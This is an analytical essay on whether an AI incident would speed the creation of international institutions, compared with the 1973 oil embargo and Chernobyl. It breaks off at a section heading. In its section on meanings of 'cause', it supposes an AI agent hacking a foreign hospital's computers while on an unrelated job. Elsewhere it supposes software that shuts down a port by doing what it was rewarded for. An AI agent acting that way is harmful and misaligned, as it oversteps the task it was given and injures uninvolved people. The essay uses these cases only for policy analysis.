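# Would an AI Incident Have the Clear Cause and Cross-Border Harm That Speed the Building of International Institutions?

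## What a clear cause and cross-border harm are supposed to do

Governments build many of their joint institutions after something has gone wrong. These institutions include bodies with their own staff, treaties, and standing procedures between states, such as a rule that a country must warn its neighbours of a nuclear accident. All of them take long negotiation, and in ordinary years most governments have more pressing business. A shock, meaning a sudden harmful event that forces a problem onto governments' agendas, can shorten the process. Governments agreed new arrangements within months of the 1973 oil embargo and the 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl. A common explanation for this speed is that people could see where the harm had come from and that it affected several countries at once.

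The same explanation now appears in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), where governments have agreed on little that binds them. In 2024 the United Nations found that only the seven wealthy members of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important international initiatives on AI governance, and that a hundred other states had joined none. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review essay on AI and international law, cites that count and concludes that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". He argues that it took the First World War to create the League of Nations and the Second to create the United Nations. He offers climate change as a warning, because governments still struggle to act on this slow-moving crisis even though scientists largely agree about it.

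If Chesterman is right, how quickly governments build international institutions for AI depends heavily on what kind of crisis AI produces. Its cause might be obvious, or governments might argue about it for years. The damage might spread across a continent or stay inside one firm.

### Why the two features should matter

The source of a shock is the country, firm or system in which the harm started. When the source is clear, governments need no long inquiry into whether the shock was an accident, an attack or a natural event. The remedy is also easier to name, because everyone knows what has to be watched or repaired. While the source is in doubt, any government that dislikes the likely remedy can ask for more evidence or adopt whichever explanation is least burdensome for it.

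Cross-border harm, meaning damage in states other than the one where the event began, gives several governments a shared interest in preventing it. If an event harms only the country where it began, that country's government can usually fix the problem with its own laws, and its neighbours have little reason to work on a treaty. Once the damage crosses a border, the governments of the victims abroad cannot remove the danger by themselves, because it begins where they have no authority.

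How evenly the harm falls matters too, because a state that only exports harm has much less to gain from an agreement. Oran Young, a political scientist who studied environmental agreements, gave acid rain as an example in his 1989 article *The politics of international regime formation*. Some European countries, including West Germany, were both major producers and important victims of the pollution. Young thought this made an acid rain agreement easier to devise in Europe than in North America.

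The two features can also work against each other. A clear cause often points to a culprit, and negotiators usually need the culprit's signature. Other governments may blame one reckless country or one badly run company and decide that they need no new rules themselves. So the events most likely to speed agreement may be those in which the facts are clear and most governments can imagine the next incident starting in their own country.

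### Policy windows, focusing events and causal stories

Much of the theory of shocks comes from the study of politics within single countries. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* that policy changes when three things coincide: officials accept that a problem exists, somebody has a workable solution ready, and the political mood favours action. He called this short period a policy window. Advocates use it to present proposals they have promoted for years as solutions to the current problem. A disaster can make a problem hard to deny, but it does not provide a solution or the votes to pass one.

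Thomas Birkland developed Kingdon's loose account of crises into a more precise concept, the focusing event. In *After Disaster*, he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out why some disasters change policy. Mowl (2005), in *Disaster Politics and Agenda Setting*, lists the elements of the definition. A focusing event is sudden and rare, does harm or reveals harm to come, concentrates that harm on one area or community of interest, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at the same time. The definition requires neither a clear cause nor cross-border harm. Incidents inside a technology company may not meet the timing condition, since the company can know about them well before anyone else does.

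Birkland's own findings leave it uncertain how much a focusing event resolves. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, reported that most focusing events change which issues dominate a field of policy, and that organised groups often work afterwards to expand or contain an issue. Birkland (2018) found it appealing to assume that events reduce ambiguity and so speed up policies that address the real problem, but thought the assumption needed careful examination.

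Deborah Stone's work helps explain why ambiguity can outlast the event. Her article "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989) is about how people in politics fight over causes. A causal story is an account of an event that names a cause and a culprit and so implies a remedy. Stone sorted these stories into four kinds, which the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* also sets out. In an accidental story, fate or nature causes the harm, as in a hurricane, and nobody is at fault. In an intentional story, somebody causes the harm knowingly, as when a company chooses profit over pollution control. In an inadvertent story, people act on purpose but cause harm they did not intend. In a mechanical story, the harm comes through a machine, or through people who act like one, carrying out what somebody else set in motion.

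A single AI incident could support all four. Suppose that software run by a company in one country shuts down a port in another. The company may blame a freak fault, while its critics blame carelessness. The government that owns the port may suspect sabotage, and an engineer may say that the system did exactly what its designers had rewarded it for doing. Depending on which account prevails, the remedy could be nothing, a lawsuit, sanctions or a technical standard. If two governments back incompatible accounts, no treaty text can satisfy both.

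Boin, 't Hart and McConnell's *Crisis exploitation* describes the struggle that follows a disaster as a framing contest. Governments and their critics try to escape blame, gain political strength and defend the policies they already hold, and they interpret the event, its causes and its lessons accordingly. A clear source would shorten only part of that contest, because the parties could agree on where an event began and still fight over who should answer for it and what should change.

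Young studied how shocks affect international regimes, which Levy, Young and Zürn's survey of the field describes as sets of principles, norms and rules that influence how states and their subjects behave. Young (1982) listed outside forces among the three main pressures that change an existing regime, along with internal contradictions and shifts in power. In his 1989 article, he treated the creation of a regime as bargaining among parties who must all accept the result, and he thought that an outside shock improved the odds of success. He cautioned that a shock may have a different effect on a regime that already exists. For example, the United States refused to ratify a 1984 protocol that would have prolonged the international fur seal regime. Observers widely attributed the refusal to a sharp fall in seal numbers and to the belief of many American animal-rights advocates that the regime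 was inadequate.

### Who applies the claim to AI

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) give the fullest version for AI in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from Chatham House, a policy institute in London. Writing in March 2026, they judged binding agreement on frontier AI close to impossible, because the United States and China put national advantage first and international bodies lack enforcement power. They argued that an AI crisis could change this quickly if governments had prepared for it. Their precedents include Chernobyl, the financial crisis of 2007–08, and the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which governments changed financial monitoring and security cooperation. They also say that a crisis does not guarantee change, and that the opportunity passes as attention moves on.

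The financial crisis is their best example of international success. Losses on American subprime mortgages, home loans to borrowers with weak credit, spread through banks that lent to one another. Asset values fell by more than two trillion dollars, and all the major economies faced failing banks and frozen credit at the same time. Finance ministries and central banks already had emergency powers and were used to working together. In April 2009, about seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, G20 leaders turned a loose forum of regulators into the Financial Stability Board, and bank supervisors later wrote stricter capital rules called Basel III.

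Wilkinson and colleagues credit this to four conditions: harm that fell evenly on the major powers, institutions that already existed, a shared understanding of what was happening, and authority concentrated in few hands. All four held at once, so we can't tell from this case which of them mattered. Their phrase "clear causation" fits how losses passed from bank to bank, which regulators understood fairly soon, but it doesn't fit the question of blame. The four Republican members of the official American inquiry dissented from its report in 2011, and governments had agreed on the new rules without agreeing on who was at fault.

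The Chatham House team place COVID-19, a worldwide emergency with a contested origin, at the other end. They list the kinds of crisis least likely to lead to lasting governance: those with disputed origins, those in which expertise has become politicized, and those in which governments can blame particular actors and so avoid admitting a shared vulnerability. The last kind matters most here because it means that a clear culprit can hurt the chances of lasting governance as much as an unknown one.

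Nuclear accidents allow a closer comparison, because the technology and the international body stay the same. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Some 140,000 people left the area, although the release of radioactive material was negligible and none of the harm reached another country. Foreign governments asked for reports and sent observers. The American industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that December to inspect its own plants, and in 1982 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began to send review teams to any country that invited them. Governments did not negotiate a treaty until fallout from Chernobyl had crossed Europe. That fits the claim about cross-border harm, but Chernobyl was also far more destructive, so we cannot tell from these two accidents how much of the difference in response was due to harm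 crossing borders and how much to its scale.

The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan received the same top rating on the international severity scale as Chernobyl, and its source was never in doubt, but IAEA members responded with a non-binding action plan. Possible reasons are that much of the damage stayed in Japan and that the conventions of 1986 already existed, so governments had less left to build.

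In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that common industrial gases could destroy the ozone layer, but manufacturers held off regulation for about a decade. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase the gases out. The threat was worldwide and its mechanism increasingly clear, but by then the UN Environment Programme also had talks under way, and the chemical company DuPont had substitutes to sell and had dropped its opposition.

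In the cases where institutions were built quickly, the cause was undisputed and the harm crossed borders, but three other conditions also held. There was a body with experts and the standing to convene rivals, someone had already worked out a remedy, and the major powers had some reason of their own to cooperate. Any of these conditions might explain the speed. AI largely lacks such a body, since no existing organisation combines deep technical knowledge with the authority to convene the United States and China.

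### Three meanings of "cause"

"Clear cause" can refer to the source (where the harm started), responsibility (which people or organisations have to answer for it), or the mechanism (the technical or human reason it happened). At Three Mile Island, the source was one plant, and the mechanism was a cooling fault that equipment failures and operators' mistakes made worse. Responsibility fell on the plant's owners and the federal regulator. Attribution means establishing the source and responsibility and stating them publicly, so a government can attribute an event before engineers understand the mechanism.

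An AI incident may fit one of these meanings but not another, especially if it involves an AI agent. An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. After a person gives it a goal, the model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action, often without anyone approving each step. The operator may learn what happened only from the logs.

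Suppose that such an agent breaks into a foreign hospital's computers while doing an unrelated job. Investigators might trace the intrusion to one company's account within hours. Explaining why the agent did it could take much longer, because no line of code records the reason, and methods for examining a model's internal workings are still developing. Responsibility might fall on the developer, the customer who set the task, or a government that licensed neither of them. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, no provider holds logs of its use, and investigators may not be able to identify even the source. Chesterman wants minimal transparency rules so that an AI system's conduct remains attributable to a person, a company or a state.

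The three meanings probably do not matter equally to diplomats. They can write rules about warning and inspection once they know the source and roughly understand the mechanism. Settling who was responsible helps the victims, but it can also lead every other government to consider the matter closed.

### Five questions for every case

A fair test has to ask the same things of an oil embargo, a pandemic and a runaway program:

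1. How soon did outsiders know the source, and how soon did the government or firm concerned admit it?
2. Where did the harm land?
3. Whom did governments and the public blame?
4. What body or draft agreement already existed?
5. What did governments build, and how fast?

The first question has two parts because people may know what happened long before anyone admits it, and a firm's silence can delay diplomacy even after its rivals have guessed the truth. The question about existing bodies and drafts helps avoid crediting a shock with the results of years of earlier work. The last question requires a precise description of the result, because a new organisation, a binding treaty and a hotline between two capitals are very different achievements. National laws and company promises can be useful, but they are not international institutions.

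### The trouble with famous cases

The main objection to this method is that it selects cases by their outcome. People remember the embargo and Chernobyl as precedents because institutions followed. Someone who studies only such events may conclude that a clear source and cross-border harm cause institutions to form, without counting the shocks that had the same features and produced no institutions. Boin and 't Hart (2022), in *From Crisis to Reform*, warn against too much optimism about crisis-induced change, since many crises bring no reform. Baumgartner (2025), introducing a collection of studies on crises in fields from migration to defence, likewise calls crisis-driven change conditional and selective.

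Similar doubts apply to drawing lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do this and repeats cautions found in some of them: history offers no direct counterfactuals, there is only one nuclear age to learn from, and the surviving record may be biased.

Her review also covers Hiroshima, a shock with a clear cause that did not produce the institution the United States wanted. Nobody doubted who had dropped the bomb or what it could do. The United States then proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to cement American dominance. The IAEA, which Chesterman traces to the atomic bombings, was not created until 1957 and had much weaker powers than the plan had proposed.

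The cases below partly answer the objection. Besides the embargo and Chernobyl, they include a pandemic whose origin governments still dispute, cyberattacks that one state blames on another, and failures for which the public could blame a single company, such as the collapse of the German bank Herstatt in 1974. Some of these shocks led to very little institution-building. A shock with a clear cause and cross-border harm that produced no new institutions would count against the claim, and so would a shock of disputed origin after which governments built them quickly.

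This is still a small, hand-picked set, and it leaves out the shocks that everyone has forgotten. The AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 are also so recent that an empty answer to the last question may only mean that governments have not finished responding.

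## The 1973 oil embargo: a declared cause and a disputed culprit

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel to recover land it had occupied since 1967. Eleven days later most Arab oil exporters announced that they would cut production until they won a political settlement. They named themselves, their targets and their purpose, so nobody had to investigate where the shock came from. Even so, many Americans blamed others for that winter's shortages, and economists still disagree about how much of the damage the Arab states caused.

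### What the producers announced

Oil exporters made two decisions in two days, and later accounts often treat them as one. The first was a price increase. Since 1971, the oil companies and the governments of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) had set prices in long-term agreements. The posted price, the reference price for those governments' taxes, had risen gradually to $2.90 a barrel for light Saudi crude by February 1973. Talks on a much larger increase opened on 8 October, and the companies stalled. On 16 October the Persian Gulf producers, including non-Arab Iran, raised the price 70 percent to $5.12 without the companies' agreement.

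According to the chronology in Oil & Gas Journal's *The 1973 oil embargo* (2005), Arab ministers meeting in Kuwait on 17 October agreed to cut oil production by 5 percent from September's level and by a further 5 percent every month until Israel's opponents got what they wanted. Iraq walked out because it wanted to nationalise Western oil companies and objected that a general cut punished friends and enemies alike. The Organization of Arab Petroleum Exporting Countries (OAPEC) could act only by consensus, so the other ministers reconvened under a different name.

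The exporters gave their reasons in a communiqué usually published under the name of OAPEC (1973). They said they had pumped more oil than their own economies needed, for the sake of the consuming countries, while Israel kept the territory it had taken in June 1967 and ignored United Nations resolutions.

At first the ministers only recommended that the United States bear the largest cut. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates announced embargoes on 18 October. The next day, President Nixon asked Congress for $2.2 billion in military aid to Israel. Saudi Arabia, which had held back until then, stopped all shipments to the United States. The Arab states extended the embargo to the Netherlands, which they accused of helping the American airlift to Israel, and to Portugal and South Africa. They promised friendly countries their usual supplies and told neutral ones to expect 5 percent less. In November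 they increased the production cut to 25 percent.

*The Current State of the Arab Oil Embargo*, a CIA paper written that November, estimated that Arab exports had fallen by about 4.5 million barrels a day, from 19.5 million to about 15 million. The agency expected the loss of Arab oil by the end of the month to equal 12 percent of consumption in the United States, 9 percent in Japan and 8 percent in Western Europe, although tankers already at sea would delay the full effect for several weeks. It also reported that some Arab countries had not applied the cuts rigorously. Foreign governments therefore knew from the first day who was cutting supply, but had to estimate how much oil was missing.

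On 1 January 1974 the Gulf producers more than doubled the posted price of oil to $11.65 a barrel, about four times its level in February 1973. By then the Arab governments were softening their terms. In October Saudi Arabia had demanded Israel's full withdrawal from the occupied territories, but in December it asked only for a gradual one. A communiqué printed in the Algerian newspaper El Moudjahid (1973) on 27 December kept the embargo on the United States and the Netherlands but welcomed the neutral positions of some members of Congress.

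In January the ministers raised production by 10 percent instead of making the next cut. According to Oil & Gas Journal, the Saudis feared that very high prices would ruin Western European economies, strengthen the communist bloc and speed the search for substitutes. The Arab states lifted the embargo on the United States on 18 March 1974 and on the Netherlands on 11 July, without securing the withdrawal they had demanded.

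### How a boycott of a few countries reached every importer

Producers could choose their first buyer but could not control what happened to the oil afterwards. Crude from one field can usually replace crude from another, and a handful of international companies owned or chartered most of the tankers. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a free-market research organisation in Washington, companies and traders resold to the United States some of the oil that Arab states had shipped to Europe. They used the rest in Europe, which let them send non-Arab oil across the Atlantic.

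An invented example shows why this made the boycott so easy to get around. Suppose the boycotting producers export 50 units of oil and the other producers also export 50. Country A, the target, uses 40 units, and countries B and C use 30 each. Each country buys half its oil from each group of producers. The table gives the total each country receives, followed in brackets by the amounts from the boycotting producers and from the others.

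| Situation | Country A (the target) | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boycott | 40 (20 + 20) | 30 (15 + 15) | 30 (15 + 15) |
| Boycott of A, with production unchanged | 40 (0 + 40) | 30 (25 + 5) | 30 (25 + 5) |
| Boycott of A, with boycotters' production down by a fifth | 36 (0 + 36) | 27 (20 + 7) | 27 (20 + 7) |

If the tankers had never changed course, country A would have lost half its supply. After rerouting, the boycott alone only makes A's oil travel farther. When the boycotting producers also pump a fifth less, 90 units reach the market instead of 100, and if companies spread the loss evenly, each country receives 10 percent less, whether or not it was a target of the boycott. The shortage also raises prices. People cannot quickly replace their cars or their heating, so suppose they use only 1 percent less oil for every 10 percent rise in price. The price then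 has to roughly double before demand falls by 10 percent, and every importer pays the new price on every barrel it buys.

Reporting from Europe that winter matches the last row better than the producers' promises do. Time's *Slipping Around the Embargo* reported that serious shortfalls were expected in Britain, West Germany and Italy, which the Arab states had classed as friendly or neutral, while hotels in the embargoed Netherlands were sometimes so warm that guests opened the windows. The Dutch had an advantage because Rotterdam's refineries handled oil for much of the continent. Even after the embargo, Oil & Gas Journal notes, the country had almost twice as much oil available as it needed for its own consumption.

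The Cato Institute goes further and calls the embargo economically meaningless because American import volumes held steady. That is hard to reconcile with a fall in total exports, since steady imports in one large country would have meant deeper losses for others. The claim is more persuasive about the boycott than about the cut in production. The cut and the price rise spread the harm across borders, and the ministers who classed countries as friends or enemies had little control over which countries were hurt.

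### Whom people blamed

The Arab states had publicly accepted responsibility, but Americans in surveys begun in November 1973 widely blamed the federal government and the oil companies for the crisis. *Evolution of public response to the energy crisis*, a 1974 article in *Science*, reports the surveys, which were conducted for two federal bodies. Only 25 percent of respondents considered the crisis the country's most important problem, and the researchers thought this answer depended on whether people had run short of gasoline themselves. Most expected plenty of gasoline within five years.

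Motorists could reasonably blame those culprits because there were already problems at home. The government had controlled oil prices since 1971, which kept gasoline cheap and encouraged drivers to use more of it than filling stations could obtain. More than a thousand stations had closed for lack of fuel by June 1973, four months before any Arab minister announced a cut.

Distrust of energy companies also preceded the embargo. The Texas Observer (1973) reprinted a Washington Post report of 19 October in which a federal economist said that at least 13 major natural gas producers had understated their reserves while the industry was using the claimed shortage to justify higher prices. The report was about gas, but readers who believed it could easily have believed that oil companies were holding back supplies too.

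EBSCO's *Arab Oil Producers Curtail Oil Shipments to Industrial States* recounts that Saudi officials had also repeatedly warned Henry Kissinger and others, often through the oil companies, that American help for Israel in another war would almost certainly bring retaliation in the oil market. That winter, several European governments likewise blamed the United States for provoking the embargo.

Nobody disputed the source of the shock, but there were at least three explanations of who was to blame for it. Arab ministers blamed Israel's occupation and its American backers. Many Americans blamed their own government and the oil companies, and some of America's allies blamed American foreign policy. The first explanation implied that Israel should withdraw, the second that the companies should be more tightly controlled, and the third that the United States should change its foreign policy.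 An international body to share oil was not the natural remedy under any of these explanations.

### What did the damage

At the time, the obvious account was that the Arab states withheld oil and prices rose. Economists call this a supply shock, and for years most accepted it as a main cause of the stagflation of the 1970s, the combination of high inflation and a stagnant economy. Resources' *Energy in Crisis* disputed this account at the time, arguing that the shortfall officials had forecast for the winter was larger than the extra oil Arab countries could have supplied at short notice in normal times.

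The best-known challenge is *Do We Really Know that Oil Caused the Great Stagflation?* (Barsky and Kilian, 2002), which argues that loose monetary policy produced a boom that drove up demand for oil. It notes that the prices of other industrial commodities, which Arab producers did not control, rose steeply before the embargo. Oil did not rise with them because the agreements of 1971 held its price down. Buyers therefore wanted more cheap oil, and producers pumped more until they ran out of spare capacity. By the autumn of 1973, Saudi Arabia and Iran were producing almost as much as they could sustain.

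When the producers broke the agreements, the price jumped and production fell. A supply shock would produce the same figures, but Barsky and Kilian think most of the jump brought oil up to the price an open market would already have set. They add that producers had discussed an embargo by July 1973, before the war, and that the producers lifted it once prices were high enough, though it had not achieved its political aims.

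Earlier embargoes support part of this case. Arab states also tried to use oil as a weapon during the wars of 1956 and 1967, but failed because American wells could pump extra oil for Europe and Japan. In a 1974 television programme, *Energy Crisis*, the former interior secretary Stewart Udall recalled that spare capacity in Texas had served as a "national surge tank". By March 1971 American production had reached full capacity for the first time. Arab embargoes with a similar motive had therefore caused little harm until the market was tight.

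Barsky and Kilian also say that half of the fourfold rise in price came before the embargo, since oil roughly doubled by 16 October and doubled again in January. This is true in percentage terms, but most of the dollar increase came in January. The first rise, from $2.90 to $5.12 a barrel, added $2.22, and the second, to $11.65, added $6.53.

In Resources' *A Primer on Oil Price Shocks Past and Present*, Kilian later estimated that supply disruptions explain at most 25 percent of the rise in oil's inflation-adjusted price. He compared oil with freely traded metals and industrial raw materials, so the estimate assumes that oil's price would have risen roughly in step with theirs.

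Barsky and Kilian were arguing chiefly against the economist James Hamilton, who traced the major oil shocks to political events in the Middle East. Hamilton's side replies that economic motives were real but cannot explain why Arab producers chose differently from non-Arab producers facing the same market, or why some of the most militant advocates of the embargo had no oil to sell. Arab output in November was 4.4 million barrels a day below its September level, a drop equal to about 7.5 percent of world production, and producers elsewhere made up little of it. Kilian answers that Saudi and Kuwaiti output was unusually high in September and would have fallen somewhat anyway.

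Morris Adelman, an energy economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejected both scarcity and politics as the main explanation. In *The Real Oil Problem*, he blamed a "clumsy and shortsighted cartel" of oil producers. His *The first oil price explosion 1971-1974* traces Saudi crude from $1.21 a barrel in 1970 to about $11 by the end of 1974 and finds nothing in that history to support a model of resource scarcity. Excess demand cannot explain why producers raised what they charged by roughly another 50 percent during 1974, when storage tanks were overflowing and unused capacity had grown to more than 10 million barrels a day, a third of output. Barsky and Kilian partly agree, since they think OPEC's market power mattered most after January 1974, when it kept prices high during a recession.

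Price controls had a narrower but visible effect. Resources' *Forty Years Later* argues that American controls made the shortage worse by holding back new domestic production. The controls also help explain the long queues at gas stations, which a higher price alone would not have produced.

Part of this dispute is over what counts as a supply shock. Kilian counts only events that come from outside the economy, which excludes a producer cutting output to profit from a boom. A minister in Paris or Tokyo had no reason to draw that distinction, because his country was short of oil either way and knew who had cut production. The economists' strongest doubts also came too late to affect diplomacy. *From the Stagflation to the Great Inflation* (Goutsmedt, 2020) shows that supply shocks were still central to economists' explanations in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and that a new literature appeared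 only in the 1990s, when the importers' agreement was nearly twenty years old.

### The importers compete, and then agree

The harm reached every importer, but they did not cooperate at first. On 6 November 1973 the nine members of the European Community called on Israel to end its occupation of the territories it had held since 1967. Arab ministers rewarded all of them except the Netherlands by sparing them the next monthly cut. Japan issued a similar statement on 22 November. When the Dutch asked their partners to share oil, Britain and France refused because they feared losing their place on the list of friendly countries. The Dutch hinted that they might withhold the natural gas that several neighbours relied on.

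Buyers also bid against one another. At an Iranian auction in December, some offered about $17 a barrel, more than three times the posted price, which showed producers how much more they could charge. Oil companies protected the Netherlands that winter by rerouting supplies, while its allies did little.

The importers already had a forum in which they could have done better, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of industrial democracies with an oil committee. Its European members had an older plan for sharing oil in an emergency, which they did not use. American officials had told an OECD meeting in November 1968 that the United States would soon be unable to make up for an embargo, but five years later the members still had not agreed on a new plan that included North America and Japan.

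Thirteen importing governments met in Washington in February 1974, and all except France agreed to work on a joint plan. In November 1974 the OECD set up the International Energy Agency (IEA), and sixteen governments signed a treaty that required them to hold emergency stocks and share oil. Sharing would begin if the group or any single member lost more than 7 percent of its supply.

The rule about single members directly addressed the Dutch case, and the winter's experience helps explain why governments accepted it. Britain had faced shortages even though the Arab states treated it as a friend, so a private understanding with them had turned out to be much less useful than it seemed in November. Every government could also imagine being the next target. A sharing treaty gave them a commitment they could plan around, whereas in 1973 they had depended on decisions by private companies. The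 United States wanted a common front among consumers and could offer its allies both oil and military protection, so they had much to lose by staying out. France still stayed out, because it preferred to deal with the producers directly and thought a bloc of consumers would antagonise them.

The importers could also avoid the hardest arguments. They did not have to agree about Israel, the oil companies or the cause of inflation, since stockpiling and sharing oil would help regardless. They also did not need the producers to sign, whereas an agreement about AI might well need the culprit to sign. Avoiding those arguments limited what the treaty achieved. It protected its members against a sudden loss of supply but did nothing to bring down the high oil prices that had caused much of the harm.

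### Answers to the five questions

1. **How soon outsiders knew the source, and when those concerned admitted it.** Both happened at once, on 17 October 1973, because the producers announced the cuts themselves. How rigorously each of them carried out the cuts was harder to tell.
2. **Where the harm landed.** It reached every country that imported oil, including those the producers had promised to spare.
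3. **Whom governments and the public blamed.** Americans mainly blamed their own government and the oil companies. Several European governments blamed American policy towards Israel, and the producers blamed Israel and its supporters.
4. **What already existed.** The OECD had an oil committee and a European sharing plan that its members left unused. There was no working arrangement that joined Europe, North America and Japan.
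5. **What governments built, and how fast.** They created a new international agency and a binding treaty about thirteen months after the first cut. The embargo on the United States had ended eight months earlier, so it was the continuing high price and the fear of another embargo that kept the negotiators at work.

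## Chernobyl's fallout in 1986: a source found by its neighbours

Unlike the oil exporters of 1973, who announced what they were doing, the Soviet government kept quiet for nearly three days after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. Its neighbours had to find the source of the radiation themselves, and Swedish scientists traced it to a Soviet nuclear plant within about six hours of their first alarm. Governments adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents exactly five months after the explosion, although experts kept arguing for years about why the reactor had exploded.

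### From the alarm to the admission

The explosion happened at 01:23 on a Saturday, during an electrical test. The wind carried part of the radioactive cloud north-west and north over the Baltic Sea, according to Persson, Rodhe and De Geer's *The Chernobyl accident*. Readings began to rise at some of Sweden's 25 automatic radiation stations on Sunday, but officials did not start collecting them systematically until Monday.

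Just before 7 a.m. on Monday, 28 April, a worker set off the radiation detector at the Forsmark nuclear plant, on the coast north of Stockholm, and so did everyone who followed. Kyiv Post reports that the contamination was on their shoes. Forsmark's managers assumed their own plant had leaked and sent about 800 people away.

Evidence against a leak at Forsmark built up during the morning. Instruments inside the reactor buildings and on the chimneys showed nothing unusual. *Consequences in Sweden of the Chernobyl accident* (Snihs, 1986) mentions radioactivity on cars, on the ground and in puddles. Staff also found iodine in rainwater in a boat two or three kilometres away. Then a research centre 200 kilometres down the coast reported abnormal levels, and Finland and Denmark confirmed the same. A leak at one Swedish plant could hardly have reached all these places at once.

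The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986), the regulator's own account, reports that the news reached the National Defence Research Institute at 12:15. The institute ran a network of air filters designed to detect secret nuclear tests. Its staff analysed the latest filter from Stockholm and concluded from the mix of radioactive substances that a reactor accident had happened somewhere. That morning's calculation traced the air over Stockholm to Latvia or Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. By about 13:00 the staff had ruled out every Swedish reactor and listed five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl.

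Christer Persson, a meteorologist, had meanwhile traced the air's path backwards on his own initiative, using a research model. The regulator's telephone lines were jammed, so he sent his result by fax. Sweden's embassy in Moscow asked the Soviet authorities whether there had been an accident, and they denied it. The embassy asked again that afternoon and got no confirmation. Persson told Kyiv Post that he had begun to fear he had made a mistake and caused a political crisis with a superpower. That evening a Soviet television newsreader announced that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl and that a government commission was at work.

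### Why scientists can trace fallout

Reactors and bombs both split uranium or plutonium atoms, but they leave different mixtures behind. Caesium-137 comes from the splitting itself, so both produce it. Caesium-134 forms mainly when ordinary caesium, left over from earlier fission, absorbs a neutron. This takes months inside a working reactor, so a bomb, which finishes in a fraction of a second, makes almost none. On a filter that collected air near Stockholm from 28 to 30 April, the radioactivity of the caesium-134 was about half that of the caesium-137. The filter also held plenty of iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days, and tellurium-132, which loses half in little more than three. The material therefore came from a reactor that had been running only days before, not from an old waste store.

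The mixture also depends on the fuel, the reactor's design and how its operators run it. Chemistry in Australia calls the mixture a signature of the plant it came from.

Meteorologists trace fallout back towards its source by starting at the place and time of the measurement, using recorded winds to work out where the air was shortly before, and repeating the step for several days. Small errors accumulate, and air at different heights takes different routes, so the method usually identifies a corridor rather than a single plant. As Jensen and Lindhe explain in *Monitoring the fallout*, suspicion first fell on Ignalina in Lithuania, which is much closer to Sweden than Chernobyl is. The Swedes could be confident that the source was a Soviet reactor, but they could not be sure which one until the Soviet announcement.

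They also checked a less likely explanation, that a Soviet satellite had fallen from orbit. Some of these satellites carried small reactors, and Sweden had twice faced the risk that one would fall on its territory. Air Force jets sampled the air at heights of up to 12 kilometres that afternoon, partly to exclude that possibility.

Fallout is good evidence because the countries it reaches can measure it with their own instruments, whereas the logs of an AI system usually stay with its operator. The Soviet government could withhold information about the reactor, but it could not stop the Finns and the Danes from checking what the Swedes had found. Soviet citizens would also soon have noticed the accident, since the government had begun evacuating Pripyat, the town next to the plant, on Sunday. The Swedish findings may therefore only have made the Soviet admission come sooner.

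Good evidence of where a release started does not guarantee that anyone will admit to it. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues analysed about 1,300 measurements, ruled out a crashed satellite and a source in Romania, and concluded that the cloud had probably come from a reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, possibly Mayak in Russia. They had far more measurements than the Swedes had on the first day in 1986, but Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* reports that no country or institution accepted responsibility and that Mayak denied being the source.

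### Where the fallout landed

United Nations agencies later estimated that more than 200,000 square kilometres of Europe received over 37,000 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of caesium-137 per square metre. Over 70 percent of that area was in what are now Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. Outside the Soviet Union, the worst patches were largely where rain had washed the cloud out of the air. Jensen and Lindhe list a preliminary reading of 300 becquerels per square metre for a Stockholm lawn where no rain had brought the fallout down, against 32,000 in ploughed soil at Tärnsjö, where it had rained heavily. Around the Swedish towns of Gävle and Sundsvall, levels exceeded 85,000 and in places reached 200,000, more than a hundred times the average left by all past weapons tests. *Hot Particles in the Environment* (Burkart and Linder, 1987) describes intensely radioactive specks found in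 Switzerland, more than 1,300 kilometres from the reactor.

Governments mostly responded by restricting food. Sweden told farmers to keep cows indoors until tests of the grass cleared their region, and the last region was cleared on 25 June. It also limited caesium-137 in food to 300 becquerels per kilogram. Regulators started from an acceptable yearly dose of five millisieverts for a one-year-old, which allowed 137 becquerels a day. For a child eating 0.3 kilograms of affected food a day, that meant about 450 becquerels per kilogram, which they rounded down. Many of the reindeer killed in the worst areas measured more than 10,000 becquerels per kilogram, a disaster for the Sami herders who lived off them.

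Poland gave iodine to more than ten million children to protect their thyroid glands. In May the European Community suspended imports of fresh food from much of eastern Europe, and then set common limits on caesium in imported food. Britain restricted the sale of sheep on nearly ten thousand farms and did not lift the last of those controls until 2012.

By far the worst damage was within the Soviet Union. Thirty-one plant workers and emergency responders died in the first months, and Soviet authorities evacuated 135,000 people. Early estimates of the population's total radiation dose were about 200 times higher for the European part of the Soviet Union than for Sweden, though scientists later revised them. Most of the harm abroad was contaminated food, lost income and fear, but that was enough to give several governments a direct interest in how the Soviet Union ran and reported on its reactors.

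### Silence, rumours and Gorbachev's speech

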